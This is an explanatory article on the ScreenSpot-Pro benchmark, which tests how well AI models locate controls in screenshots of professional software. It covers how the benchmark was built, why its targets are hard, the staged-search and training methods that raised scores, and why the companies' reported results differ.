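# ScreenSpot-Pro: a test of how well AI models locate controls on professional software screens

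## What ScreenSpot-Pro asks of a model and how it was built

ScreenSpot-Pro is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, for AI models that operate computers by looking at the screen. It contains 1,581 short written instructions, each paired with a full screenshot of professional software, such as a video editor or a circuit-design program. The model has to give the position of the one control that carries out the instruction. Researchers at the National University of Singapore, East China Normal University and Hong Kong Baptist University released it in January 2025. The best model they tried at the time found 18.9% of the controls, and leading models with image-processing tools passed 85% within a year.

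ScreenSpot-Pro tests GUI grounding, which means finding the place on a screenshot that a written instruction refers to. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the windows, menus, buttons and icons through which a person operates software. Computer-use agents, AI systems that complete tasks by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes, depend on grounding for every click. An agent can choose the right next step and still fail because it clicks the neighbouring button. Many earlier agents avoided this problem by reading the code behind a page, such as a website's HTML. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) objected in *SeeClick* that such code is long, omits layout and icons, and is hard to obtain for desktop programs. Without the code, an agent has to locate controls from the screenshot.

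In one item from *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the screenshot shows Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, and the instruction is "Refresh the file explorer". The correct control is a small unlabeled icon, and an annotator has drawn a rectangle, the target box, around its clickable area. The box runs from pixel 473 to 503 across the screen and from pixel 183 to 219 down it, so it is 30 pixels wide and 36 tall. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, receives the screenshot and the instruction and writes a pair of coordinates. The answer (490, 200) is correct. The answer (510, 200), seven pixels past the right edge, is wrong and scores the same as a click in the opposite corner of the screen.

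Most instructions are about this terse. *VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at 4.6 words. A few require more reading. One item on a Linux desktop requires the model to pick a software package to download "according to the error message in the terminal", so the model has to use a clue in one window to find the target in another.

### The earlier ScreenSpot tests

ScreenSpot-Pro is named after ScreenSpot, a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues published with SeeClick, their grounding model (a vision-language model trained to output the location of a described control). Four graduate students in computer science captured screens during routine use of phones, computers and websites, drew boxes around frequently used controls, and wrote an instruction for each. ScreenSpot contains more than 600 screenshots and 1,200 instructions. SeeClick scored 53.4% on it, and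 GPT-4V, then OpenAI's main model for images, scored 16.2%.

Errors in the test caused some of the misses. In *OS-ATLAS*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found instructions that named things absent from the screenshot, questions with several valid answers but only one box, and boxes in the wrong place. They changed 144 of the 1,272 items, or 11.3%, and released the corrected set as ScreenSpot-v2. The base version of their grounding model, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 84.1% on the corrected set. The strongest open grounding models tested in *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) now score 93% to 96% on it, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

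Li and colleagues thought both were too easy, for reasons that better labels could not fix. Both versions used everyday software, and many of their images were crops from larger screens, which left the model less to search. Li and colleagues compare the item "Sound settings", on a ScreenSpot image of 960 by 540 pixels, with "Add a new pattern", on a full ScreenSpot-Pro screen of 2560 by 1440, which has about seven times as many pixels.

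### Collecting and checking the items

To build ScreenSpot-Pro, Li and colleagues recruited people with at least five years' experience of the software and asked them to go about their normal work as far as possible while a capture tool ran in the background. When the user pressed a shortcut key, the tool took a screenshot and laid it over the screen. The user then dragged a box around a control and typed the instruction immediately, so nobody had to work out later what a click had been for.

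The items cover 23 applications and three operating systems. Li and colleagues call a control a text target if it has a written label on or beside it, even if the control is a picture, and an icon target otherwise.

| Group | Software | Text targets | Icon targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Visual Studio Code, PyCharm, Android Studio, Quartus, VMware Fusion | 154 | 145 |
| Creative | Photoshop, Premiere, Illustrator, Blender, FruitLoops Studio, Unreal Engine, DaVinci Resolve | 198 | 143 |
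| Computer-aided design (CAD) and engineering | AutoCAD, SolidWorks, Inventor, Vivado | 197 | 64 |
| Scientific | MATLAB, Origin, Stata, EViews | 144 | 110 |
| Office | Word, PowerPoint, Excel | 177 | 53 |
| Operating systems | Windows, macOS, Linux | 107 | 89 |
| Total | | 977 | 604 |

Several choices made the screens large and the controls on them small. The team preferred displays above 1920 by 1080 pixels and turned off display scaling, which enlarges text and buttons on sharp screens, so the controls are smaller than they would be for a user who leaves scaling on. When someone worked on two monitors, the tool captured both as one image. The most common size is 2560 by 1440, at 32.4% of the screenshots. Another 11.4% measure 3840 by 1080, the size of two 1920 by 1080 monitors side by side. *FocusUI* (2026), a paper on a method for processing screenshots, gives an average of 3267 by 1727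 pixels, compared with 1725 by 1657 in ScreenSpot-v2.

At least two annotators reviewed each item. They checked that the instruction referred to only one area of the screen, and that a user could carry it out on the screenshot without first opening a menu, right-clicking or switching windows. The box had to cover the whole clickable area, so the box for a menu entry includes more than its text. GPT-4 also translated each instruction into Chinese, and the authors reviewed the translations.

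An outside check suggests that the reviewing worked. Zhou and colleagues mixed 500 items from each of six grounding benchmarks and had annotators look for faults without knowing which benchmark each item came from. The annotators found faults in 4.6% of the ScreenSpot-Pro items, compared with 10.8% of those from ScreenSpot-v2. About half of the ScreenSpot-Pro faults were badly fitting boxes, and most of the rest were instructions that fitted more than one control. Zhou and colleagues were promoting their own benchmark, which had the lowest fault rate at 2.6%, but this gave them no reason to favor ScreenSpot-Pro. If the 4.6% rate holds for the whole set, about 73 items are faulty. Those faults hardly mattered when the best score was 18.9%, but they matter for scores in the nineties, because even a model that reads the screen correctly may be unable to earn the last few points.

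Li and colleagues announced the benchmark on 3 January 2025, with the data, a public leaderboard and a first paper. The version they posted to the preprint server arXiv in April also reports 48.1% accuracy for ScreenSeekeR, a method that searches the screen in stages. They presented a poster at a workshop on reasoning and planning at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and published the peer-reviewed version at ACM Multimedia in Dublin that October.

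### Scoring and target size

A prediction is correct if its point falls inside the target box. Some models answer with a rectangle, in which case its centre is used as the point. Accuracy is the share of the 1,581 instructions that a model gets right. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports micro-averages, which give every instruction equal weight whichever program it comes from.

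In the published results, OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the 977 text targets (275) and 4.0% of the 604 icon targets (24), for a total of 299 of 1,581, or 18.9%. Weighting the two kinds equally would give about 16%. The overall score is higher because most of the targets are text.

The rule can reject a click that would have worked. A web page often has two links to the same place, and only one of them has a box. Yuan and colleagues had people examine 360 clicks that the rule had marked wrong on ScreenSpot-v2. On web screenshots, 14.4% of the clicks they could judge would have done what the instruction asked. On desktop screenshots the figure was about 1%, because a desktop control usually has a single clickable area. ScreenSpot-Pro consists of desktop screenshots, so the rule probably rejects few working clicks there, although the audit covered simpler programs than AutoCAD or Blender.

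Li and colleagues report that the average target in ScreenSpot-Pro fills 0.07% of its screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 2560 by 1440 screen, 0.07% is about 2,580 pixels, or a square of roughly 51 by 51. At ScreenSpot's proportion, the square would be about 272 by 272. Many targets are much smaller than average. The refresh icon in Visual Studio Code covers 1,080 pixels, and the "disable masking" icon in Origin, a data-analysis program, covers 437. The smallest target that Zhou and colleagues measured fills 0.0017% of its screenshot, which would be about 8 by 8 pixels on the same screen.

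A random click hits a target with a probability equal to the target's share of the screen, so random clicking would score about 0.07% on average, or roughly one correct answer in the entire test.

### The first results

Li and colleagues first ran the models unaided, with one look at the whole screenshot. These are the January 2025 scores for a selection of them, in percent:

| Model | Text targets | Icon targets | All |
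|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 28.1 | 4.0 | 18.9 |
| UGround | 25.0 | 2.8 | 16.5 |
| AriaUI | 17.1 | 2.0 | 11.3 |
| CogAgent | 12.0 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| ShowUI | 10.8 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| SeeClick | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

SeeClick scored 1.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, down from 53.4% on the original ScreenSpot. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of the time, got about 13 items right, which is better than chance but too few to be useful for operating software. Larger size did not help either. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 1.0%, despite having ten times the parameters of Qwen2-VL-7B.

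Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' limited image input, small targets and cluttered professional screens. QwenVL-7B, an older model that scored 0.1%, works on images of 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking a 2560 by 1440 screenshot to that size reduces the average target to about 9 by 16 pixels, and the drawing inside an icon is mostly lost. Wu and colleagues capped the input of OS-Atlas-7B at the equivalent of 1024 by 1024 pixels, which leaves the same target about 27 pixels across.

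Targets are small because designers give most controls a fixed size in pixels, while professionals use large screens to fit more on them, so each control takes up a smaller share of the picture. Li and colleagues sorted the items in ScreenSpot-v2 by target size and found that the accuracy of all four models they examined fell as the targets shrank. Professionals also keep manuals, terminals and other tools open beside the main program, and every extra window adds controls that resemble the right one. The scores alone don't show how much of the difficulty comes from screenshot size, target size or clutter, because a very large screenshot tends to have small targets and several windows too.

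Li and colleagues sampled 78 items, three from each program or operating system, and sorted OS-Atlas-7B's mistakes by hand. The model missed 60 of the items. In 15 cases the click landed close to the target box, in 28 the model picked another icon or piece of text, and in 17 the click had no clear relation to the instruction. More precise clicking would therefore have fixed only about a quarter of the misses.

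Every model in the table did worse on icons than on text. Cheng and colleagues had already found icons harder on ScreenSpot, and professional software widens the gap. A model can find a labeled control by matching words in the instruction to words on the screen, but for an unlabeled icon it has to interpret the picture. Programs such as Origin have long toolbars of small icons that their makers expect users to have learned. The meanings of these icons rarely appear in the web pages from which most grounding models learn. Web pages are convenient for training because their code often describes each icon, for example in the text that pops up when the mouse rests on it. Of the 2.2 million screenshots in the training set for OS-Atlas, about 54,000, or 2.4%, show desktop software.

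Missing labels do not explain everything, though. The CAD and engineering group has a higher share of text targets than the test as a whole, but OS-Atlas-7B scored lowest there, at 10.3%. In AutoCAD, SolidWorks and Inventor, it found only 6 of 181 targets, although 149 have a written label. Perhaps the words on those buttons are as specialised as the icons in other programs, but densely packed toolbars could produce the same result.

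## How models learned to find small targets

OS-Atlas-7B found 18.9% of the controls in a single pass over each screenshot. Researchers have since raised scores in two ways. One is staged search, which runs an unchanged grounding model several times on smaller and smaller parts of the screen. The other is training a better grounding model. Many of the strongest systems now do both.

### Looking again at a smaller part of the screen

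Li and colleagues tried five methods on OS-Atlas-7B without retraining it. These are the results, in percent:

| Method | Text targets | Icon targets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, no help | 28.1 | 4.0 | 18.9 |
| Instruction rewriting | 30.2 | 5.6 | 20.8 |
| Iterative Splitting | 43.5 | 10.8 | 31.0 |
| Iterative Narrowing | 43.5 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| ReGround | 55.7 | 15.1 | 40.2 |
| ScreenSeekeR | 64.1 | 22.4 | 48.1 |

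GPT-4o used the screenshot to rewrite each short instruction in detail. This added only 1.9 points, so terse wording was not the main problem.

The other methods shrink the search area. In Iterative Splitting, the model guesses a position on the full screenshot, a program cuts the image into quarters, and the model guesses again inside the quarter that holds its first guess. A control near the middle of the screen can be cut in two. Iterative Narrowing avoids this by centering each crop on the latest guess, with half the width and half the height of the previous image. Both methods ran for three rounds.

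ReGround is simpler and did much better. It takes one crop of 1024 by 1024 pixels around the first guess and runs the model again on that crop. Crop size greatly affects the score. OS-Atlas-7B scored 25.1% with crops of 512 by 512, 34.2% at 768, 40.2% at 1024 and 40.1% at 1280. A small crop is more likely to miss the target, and it removes the surroundings that help a model tell one button from another. This may be why the repeated halving did worse, since two halvings already reduce a 2560 by 1440 screen to 640 by 360. The best size depends on the model, and UGround scored highest, at 28.8%, with crops of 768 by 768.

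None of this helps much if the first guess is far off. For the instruction "delete file or folder", the right button was in a File Explorer window. OS-Atlas-7B first guessed somewhere else, and ReGround then chose a file tab in a Visual Studio Code window in the background.

### ScreenSeekeR

ScreenSeekeR adds a planner, a general model that suggests where to look and leaves the exact location to the grounding model. The planner is GPT-4o, which found only 0.8% of the controls by itself but knows a lot about how programs arrange their windows. The search goes as follows:

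1. GPT-4o reads the instruction, looks at the screenshot, and names areas likely to contain the target. It also names controls likely to sit beside it, such as a "New" button next to a "Delete" button.
2. OS-Atlas-7B draws a box around each area and each neighbor that GPT-4o named.
3. A program enlarges the small boxes into candidate areas, in case a box is slightly out of place.
4. The program scores each candidate area by how many of the boxes have their centers inside it, and how close those centers are to the middle of the area.
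5. Where two candidates overlap heavily, the program drops the one with the lower score.
6. The program crops the best candidate and repeats the search inside it. Once the crop is small enough (the limit is 1,280 pixels), OS-Atlas-7B locates the target and GPT-4o checks the answer. If the search there fails, the program moves to the next candidate.

In step 4, each box counts as a vote. The program expresses the center of the box as a fraction of the candidate area's width (x′) and height (y′), so that the middle of the area is (0.5, 0.5). A vote inside the area is worth

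s = exp(−[(x′ − 0.5)² + (y′ − 0.5)²] / (2σ²)), with σ = 0.3,

and a vote outside it is worth nothing. A vote in the exact middle scores 1. One at x′ = 0.8 and y′ = 0.5 scores 0.61, and one in a corner scores 0.06. The program adds up the votes for each area. Large areas catch more votes simply because they are large, and the formula offsets this by giving little weight to votes near the edge.

Given the instruction "delete file or folder", GPT-4o chose the File Explorer window, then the bar along its top, and the search ended at the correct button.

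Li and colleagues tested the method by removing its parts one at a time. Accuracy fell from 48.1% to 41.9%, barely above ReGround, when they removed the repeated search and used only GPT-4o's first decision. It fell to 46.4% without the neighboring controls, and to 46.8% when a simple majority vote replaced the formula. Most of the advantage over ReGround therefore comes from using GPT-4o to narrow the search area repeatedly.

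The method needs a good planner. With Qwen2-VL-72B in place of GPT-4o, accuracy was 26.0%, well below that of ReGround, which has no planner. Qwen2-VL-72B tended to suggest areas such as "other tools", which gave the grounding model little information about where to look.

The rise from 18.9% to 48.1% is a 154% improvement, not the 254% that Li and colleagues report. The new score is about 254% of the old one.

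They also sorted the errors of three methods by hand, using the same 78 items as for the unaided model:

| Type of error | One look | ReGround | ScreenSeekeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose another icon | 15 | 17 | 12 |
| Chose other text | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Near miss | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| No clear relation to the instruction | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Search ended without an answer | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 36 |

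ReGround roughly halved the wrong text choices but not the wrong icon choices, since enlarging an icon does not help a model that doesn't know what the icon means. Wrong icon choices became the most common error for both search methods.

Newer models benefit more from a closer look at the screen. *SPARK*, the search method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, a later general model in the Qwen family, from 54.8% to 68.7% without retraining it. Accuracy on icons rose from 14.1% to 40.6% in CAD software and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software. By contrast, the best result for OS-Atlas-7B in a comparison of published methods in *MHVF* (2026) is 49.7%, only 1.6 points above ScreenSeekeR.

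### Rewarding a click that lands

Many early grounding models learned by imitating training data that gave the center of each control, and training penalized every other answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GTA1*, argue that this penalty teaches the model something irrelevant, because a click anywhere on a button works. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same item, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

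Their reward follows the benchmark's own rule, with 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Training then compares each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers hit the target, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each hit gets a value of +1.73 and each miss gets −0.58. If all eight miss, which is more likely with small targets, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the item.

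GTA1-7B scored 50.1%. Adding a reward for written reasoning before the answer lowered the score to 46.9%, and adding one for drawing an accurate box lowered it to 42.2%. A larger version, GTA1-32B, reached 63.6%, with 78.9% on text and 38.9% on icons. Yang and colleagues report that the model still has trouble selecting custom foreground and background colors in the image editor GIMP.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G2*, tried to fix the problem of the all-miss group. Their reward falls off smoothly with distance from the center of the target, so a near miss earns more than a wild one. The main part of it is

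R = exp(−½[(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²]),

where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the center, and σx and σy are half the width and half the height of the target box. The 30-by-36-pixel refresh icon in Visual Studio Code has its center at (488, 201). The near miss at (510, 200) earns 0 under the hit-or-miss rule and 0.34 under this one. A second part of the reward measures how well the predicted box matches the target box in position and size.

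For small targets, the reward drops quickly with distance. If a click lands 100 pixels to the right of the refresh icon's center, the main part of the reward is less than a billionth. The second part drops more slowly and is still about 0.004 at that distance if the predicted box is the right size. So for an icon this small, the reward mainly distinguishes between near misses, although comparing answers within a group can magnify small differences.

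Tang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that scored 26.8%, and trained it on about 100,000 examples from phones, websites and desktop programs. After training, the model scored 47.5% overall, with 64.7% on text and 19.6% on icons. To show that the smooth reward was responsible, they also trained the same model with a hit-or-miss reward. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, the model scored 93.3% with the smooth reward and 87.4% with the hit-or-miss one.

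The smooth reward clearly works, but that comparison is weak evidence that it works better than a hit-or-miss one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 88.8% on ScreenSpot-v2 before any of this training, so the version trained with the hit-or-miss reward ended up slightly worse than it started. Something probably went wrong in that run, because GTA1-7B learned well from the same kind of reward. Tang and colleagues report no such comparison on ScreenSpot-Pro.

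The two teams agree about reasoning. When Tang and colleagues had their model reason in writing before answering, its score on ScreenSpot-v2 fell from 93.3% to 88.7%, and it wrote 130 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 16.

### Selecting a region instead of writing coordinates

Vision-language models usually give a position by writing its coordinates as text, digit by digit. *GUI-Actor* (2025) instead uses the small patches into which the model already divides each screenshot. It adds a component that weights each patch by how well it matches the instruction. During training, all patches that touch the target box count as correct, so the model can choose any part of a button without penalty.

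The weights also give the model a list of alternative candidates. A second, smaller model, the verifier, receives the screenshot with one candidate circled in red at a time and checks whether that candidate fits the instruction. The system takes the first candidate that the verifier accepts with enough confidence.

The version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on about a million screenshots, scored 44.6%, or 47.7% with the verifier. A controlled test on the older Qwen2-VL-7B is more informative. With the same training data, the patch method scored 40.7%, compared with 15.6% for a model that wrote a point's coordinates and 13.8% for one that wrote a box's corners.

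Another experiment left Qwen2-VL-7B unchanged and trained only the new component. Accuracy rose from 1.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B alone to 22.9%, and to 35.8% with the verifier. The model could evidently recognize many controls that it could not point to, so the near-zero scores of general models in January 2025 came partly from a failure to turn what they recognized into coordinates. Icons remained hard even for the fully trained version built on Qwen2-VL-7B, which found 16.4% of them, compared with 55.8% of the text targets.

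### Learning when to crop

ReGround and ScreenSeekeR crop the image using rules written by people, but *GUI-Spotlight* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to choose where to crop. The model has three tools, which cut out a quarter of the image, cut out any rectangle, or find the spot closest to a given color and crop around it. After each crop, the model receives the new image and either crops again or answers. A program then converts the answer to a position on the full screen. If the crop begins at (1200, 300) and the model answers (85, 40), the click goes to (1285, 340).

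Training had three stages and used about 18,500 examples:

- The model first imitated 2,561 search sessions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model.
- It then practiced on 12,000 items with reinforcement learning.
- It finished with 4,000 high-resolution web pages.

The reward was 30% for a correct final answer, 50% for useful crops (split among the three tools), and 20% for correctly written commands. Standard reinforcement learning became unstable after about 300 steps, as the model wrote more and more commands the program could not read. Lei and colleagues prevented this by also training the model to imitate its own successful sessions.

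The trained model scored 52.8%, up from 38.7% for its starting model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which ByteDance had already trained to operate computers. The 18,500 examples do not include that earlier training. The same procedure brought the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to only 38.7%. Lei and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B without their training. It did worse than the trained model when it cropped repeatedly around its own clicks, and it could hardly use the trained model's tools.

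Lei and colleagues tested a reward with a bonus for clicks near the center of the target, and it did slightly worse than a hit-or-miss reward. This is not conclusive evidence against GUI-G2, because the bonus applied only inside the target's box, and clicks just outside it still received no reward.

| Method | What it changes | Starting model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-G2 | Smooth reward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5% |
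| GUI-Actor with verifier | Chooses patches instead of writing digits | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.7% |
| GTA1-7B | Hit-or-miss reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 50.1% |
| GUI-Spotlight | Learned cropping | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 52.8% |

The order in this table is weak evidence of which idea is best, because the methods differ in starting model and training data. With 1,581 items, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The controlled tests are better evidence, and the largest effect in them is GUI-Actor's gain from not writing coordinates as text.

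### Specialized and open-weight models in late 2026

Scores rose quickly after these methods appeared. H Company, a French developer of computer-use agents, released its first Holo2 models in November 2025 and reports a score of 66.1% for one of them, Holo2-30B-A3B. In February 2026 H Company (2026) announced a much larger model, Holo2-235B-A22B Preview. The company reports that this model scores 70.6% in a single step and 78.5% when allowed up to three steps to refine its answer.

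More recent systems include the grounding models in *GroundAnything* (2026) and *BiGrounder* (2026). The two highest scores below come from the comparison in *MHVF*, which repeats the figures each system's developers reported.

| System | Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KV-Ground-8B | With the DART inference method | 80.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | With zooming | 80.1% |
| Holo2-235B-A22B Preview | Up to three steps | 78.5% |
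| GroundAnything | Trained grounding model | 76.0% |
| Holo2-235B-A22B Preview | One step | 70.6% |
| BiGrounder-4B | Trained grounding model | 66.6% |
| Holo2-30B-A3B | Trained grounding model | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General model | 65.2% |

The two systems that scored above 80% use models with about 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest Holo2. The same comparison lists a score of 87.9% for GPT-5.5, a proprietary OpenAI model, using step-by-step cropping.

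General models have also caught up with many specialists. Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than GTA1-32B did in 2025, though it has less than a third of the parameters. The extra grounding training in *BiGrounder* raised Qwen3.5-9B's score only from 65.2% to 65.7%, a difference of about eight items.

Extra looks at the screenshot still help strong models, though they add fewer points than they used to. ReGround added 21.3 points to OS-Atlas-7B's score, while two further steps add 7.9 to the large Holo2's. But the large Holo2 has far fewer misses to correct, and the two gains are almost the same as a share of each model's original misses, at 26% and 27%. SPARK removed 31% of Qwen3-VL's misses.

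## Why scores in company announcements differ so much

General models from the large AI companies improved even faster than specialized grounding models, but each company ran the test in its own way. When Google DeepMind launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model found 72.7% of the controls in ScreenSpot-Pro. It listed scores of 36.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.4% for Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher than Holo2, the earlier leader according to The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race*.

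In the blog post *Gemini 3 Pro*, Google argued that the model's reliable screen understanding helps make computer-use agents "robust enough to automate repetitive tasks", and suggested software testing as another use.

About three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported scores of 86.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 64.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. GPT-5.1 therefore found about 1,015 controls according to OpenAI, compared with about 55 according to Google. The two companies were almost certainly describing the same version of GPT-5.1, since both give it 88.1% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test.

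OpenAI says both models had a Python tool, a code environment in which a model can crop, enlarge and measure an image before it answers. It set reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem, to the maximum. It says scores are "much lower" without the tool, but gives no number. Google's table labels some other tests "No tools" or "With code execution", but has no such label for ScreenSpot-Pro.

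The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.1 had no Python tool when it scored 3.5%. The two runs may also have differed in reasoning effort, image size or prompt wording, so the tool may not account for the whole 60.7-point gap. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by 69.2 points on Google's figures, but by only 8.5 points if OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.1 replaces Google's.

### What the Python tool lets a model do

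Take the refresh icon in Visual Studio Code, whose target box is 30 pixels wide and 36 tall. A model with the tool might proceed like this:

1. It looks at the whole screenshot and decides that the icon is somewhere near the top left.
2. It writes code that cuts out a square of 300 by 300 pixels, starting at (400, 100), and enlarges it four times. The icon is now 120 pixels wide and 144 tall.
3. It finds the center of the icon at (352, 404) in the enlarged picture.
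4. It divides both numbers by four and adds the corner of the square, which gives (488, 201) on the full screen.

An error of 20 pixels in step 3 becomes an error of five pixels on the screen, so the click still hits the control. An error of 20 pixels to the left or right on the original screenshot would miss it. The model can also draw a mark at its chosen point, look at the result and correct the point. ScreenSeekeR followed fixed steps, but a model with a Python tool decides where to crop and when to stop.

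Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the company's tests of that model, shows how much access to Python raises the score when the other stated settings stay the same. Opus 4.8 scored 82.3% without tools and 87.9% with Python, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored 79.5% and 87.6%. Each figure is an average of five runs at maximum effort. Python removed 32% of the misses for Opus 4.8 and 40% for Opus 4.7, compared with the 26% to 31% that extra looks removed in the staged searches described above.

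If the tool explains all of GPT-5.1's gain, it removed 63% of that model's misses, which is a lot for cropping and enlarging alone. GPT-5.1 may have been bad at turning what it saw into coordinates, as Qwen2-VL-7B was in the GUI-Actor experiments. Code can find the position another way, such as by searching the image for the icon's color.

A mismatch of scale could also produce a score near zero. Suppose a system shrinks the screenshot to half its width and height before the model receives it. The model correctly places the refresh icon at (244, 100) on the small copy, but the scoring program reads that as a position on the full screen, far outside the target box. With a Python tool, the model can check the dimensions of the original image and convert its answer. This is a guess about what might have happened to GPT-5.1, but testers have to rule it out before treating a very low score as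 a failure of vision.

The tool helps less when fine detail matters less. On MMMU-Pro, a general test of reasoning about images, it raised GPT-5.2's score only from 79.5% to 80.4%.

### How much of the screenshot reaches the model

Companies also limit the size of the images their models receive, so larger images have to be shrunk. In April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised its limit to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and about 3.75 million pixels in total, more than three times the total for earlier Claude models. The old limit was 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million in total, according to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a post on the programming site dev.to that cites Anthropic's document. The post also reports that accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 69.0% to 79.5%. Anthropic's later system card also gives 79.5% as the score without tools.

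If a screenshot is w pixels wide and h tall, with w the larger, and a model accepts at most L pixels on the longer side and P pixels in total, the picture shrinks by the factor

s = min(1, L/w, √(P/(w × h))).

For a 2560 by 1440 screenshot under the old Claude limit, L/w is 0.61 and the square root is 0.56. The smaller number applies, so a target 51 pixels wide, about the average for that screen size, shrinks to 28 pixels. Under the new limit, both numbers are slightly above 1, so the screenshot keeps its full size.

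OpenAI changed its limits at about the same time. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, from March 2026, describes a "high" setting that allows 2,048 pixels on the longer side and 2.56 million pixels in total, and an "original" setting that allows 6,000 pixels on the longer side and 10.24 million in total. The table applies the formula to a 51-pixel target on the two screen sizes discussed earlier.

| Image limit | Target width, 2560 by 1440 screen | Target width, 3840 by 1080 screen |
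|---|---|---|
| Claude before Opus 4.7 | 28 pixels | 21 pixels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51 pixels | 34 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, "high" | 41 pixels | 27 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, "original" | 51 pixels | 51 pixels |

Even the new Claude limit shrinks the two-monitor screenshots by a third. A Python tool with access to the original file can avoid this by cropping out a piece small enough to reach the model at full size.

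The dev.to post credits the whole rise from 69.0% to 79.5% to the larger images. The scores don't establish that, because Opus 4.7 differs from its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in more than image resolution. Anthropic reports that it also reasons for longer at high effort levels. To isolate the effect of resolution, someone would have to run Opus 4.7 on screenshots shrunk to the old limit.

On OSWorld-Verified, a different benchmark that tests whole computer tasks, OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex and then 74.0% with a setting that preserves the original image resolution. A gain that large makes it plausible that resolution explains much of Claude's improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro, but the two tests are too different to estimate how much.

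Sharper images cost more to process. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model's higher resolution is automatic and uses more tokens, and that users who don't need the detail can shrink their images first. Gemini 3 Pro's media_resolution setting controls the same trade-off. A developer who lowers the resolution to save money shouldn't expect the announced accuracy.

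### The scores with their settings

These are the scores that the three companies' own pages give, for their own models and for competitors:

| Model | Published by | Date | Python tool | Reasoning effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 11.4% |
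| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Nov 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | OpenAI | Dec 2025 | Yes | High | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI | Dec 2025 | Yes | Extra high | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | May 2026 | No | Maximum | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | May 2026 | Yes | Maximum | 87.6% |
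| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 2026 | No | Maximum | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 2026 | Yes | Maximum | 87.9% |

Even OpenAI's two figures are not quite comparable, because "maximum effort" meant "high" for GPT-5.1 and a new, higher level for GPT-5.2. Part of the 22-point rise may come from letting the newer model run longer.

The closest like-for-like comparison between companies is GPT-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.8, with both using Python at their highest effort. GPT-5.2 trails by 1.6 points in that comparison, but it would lead by 4 points if its score with Python were compared with Claude Opus 4.8's score without tools.

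Companies also choose their competitors' scores by different rules. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers a related model and other tests, uses competitors' self-reported figures. Where Google found none, it ran several tests itself. If Google followed the same practice in November 2025, it probably produced the 3.5% for GPT-5.1 itself. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* uses the higher of the competitor's own figure and Meta's result. Under Meta's rule, a table published after OpenAI's announcement would have shown at least 64.2% for GPT-5.1.

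### How large a lead has to be

A shared leaderboard could remove some of these differences. Li and colleagues run the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*, which uses greedy decoding. The model always writes the most probable next token, so the same screenshot and instruction should produce the same answer every time. Company tests usually allow some randomness, which is one reason Anthropic averages five runs. But the leaderboard's last listed update is from 30 September 2025, before Google launched Gemini 3 Pro. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed scores for 20 models in May 2026, but all were self-reported and the site had verified none of them.

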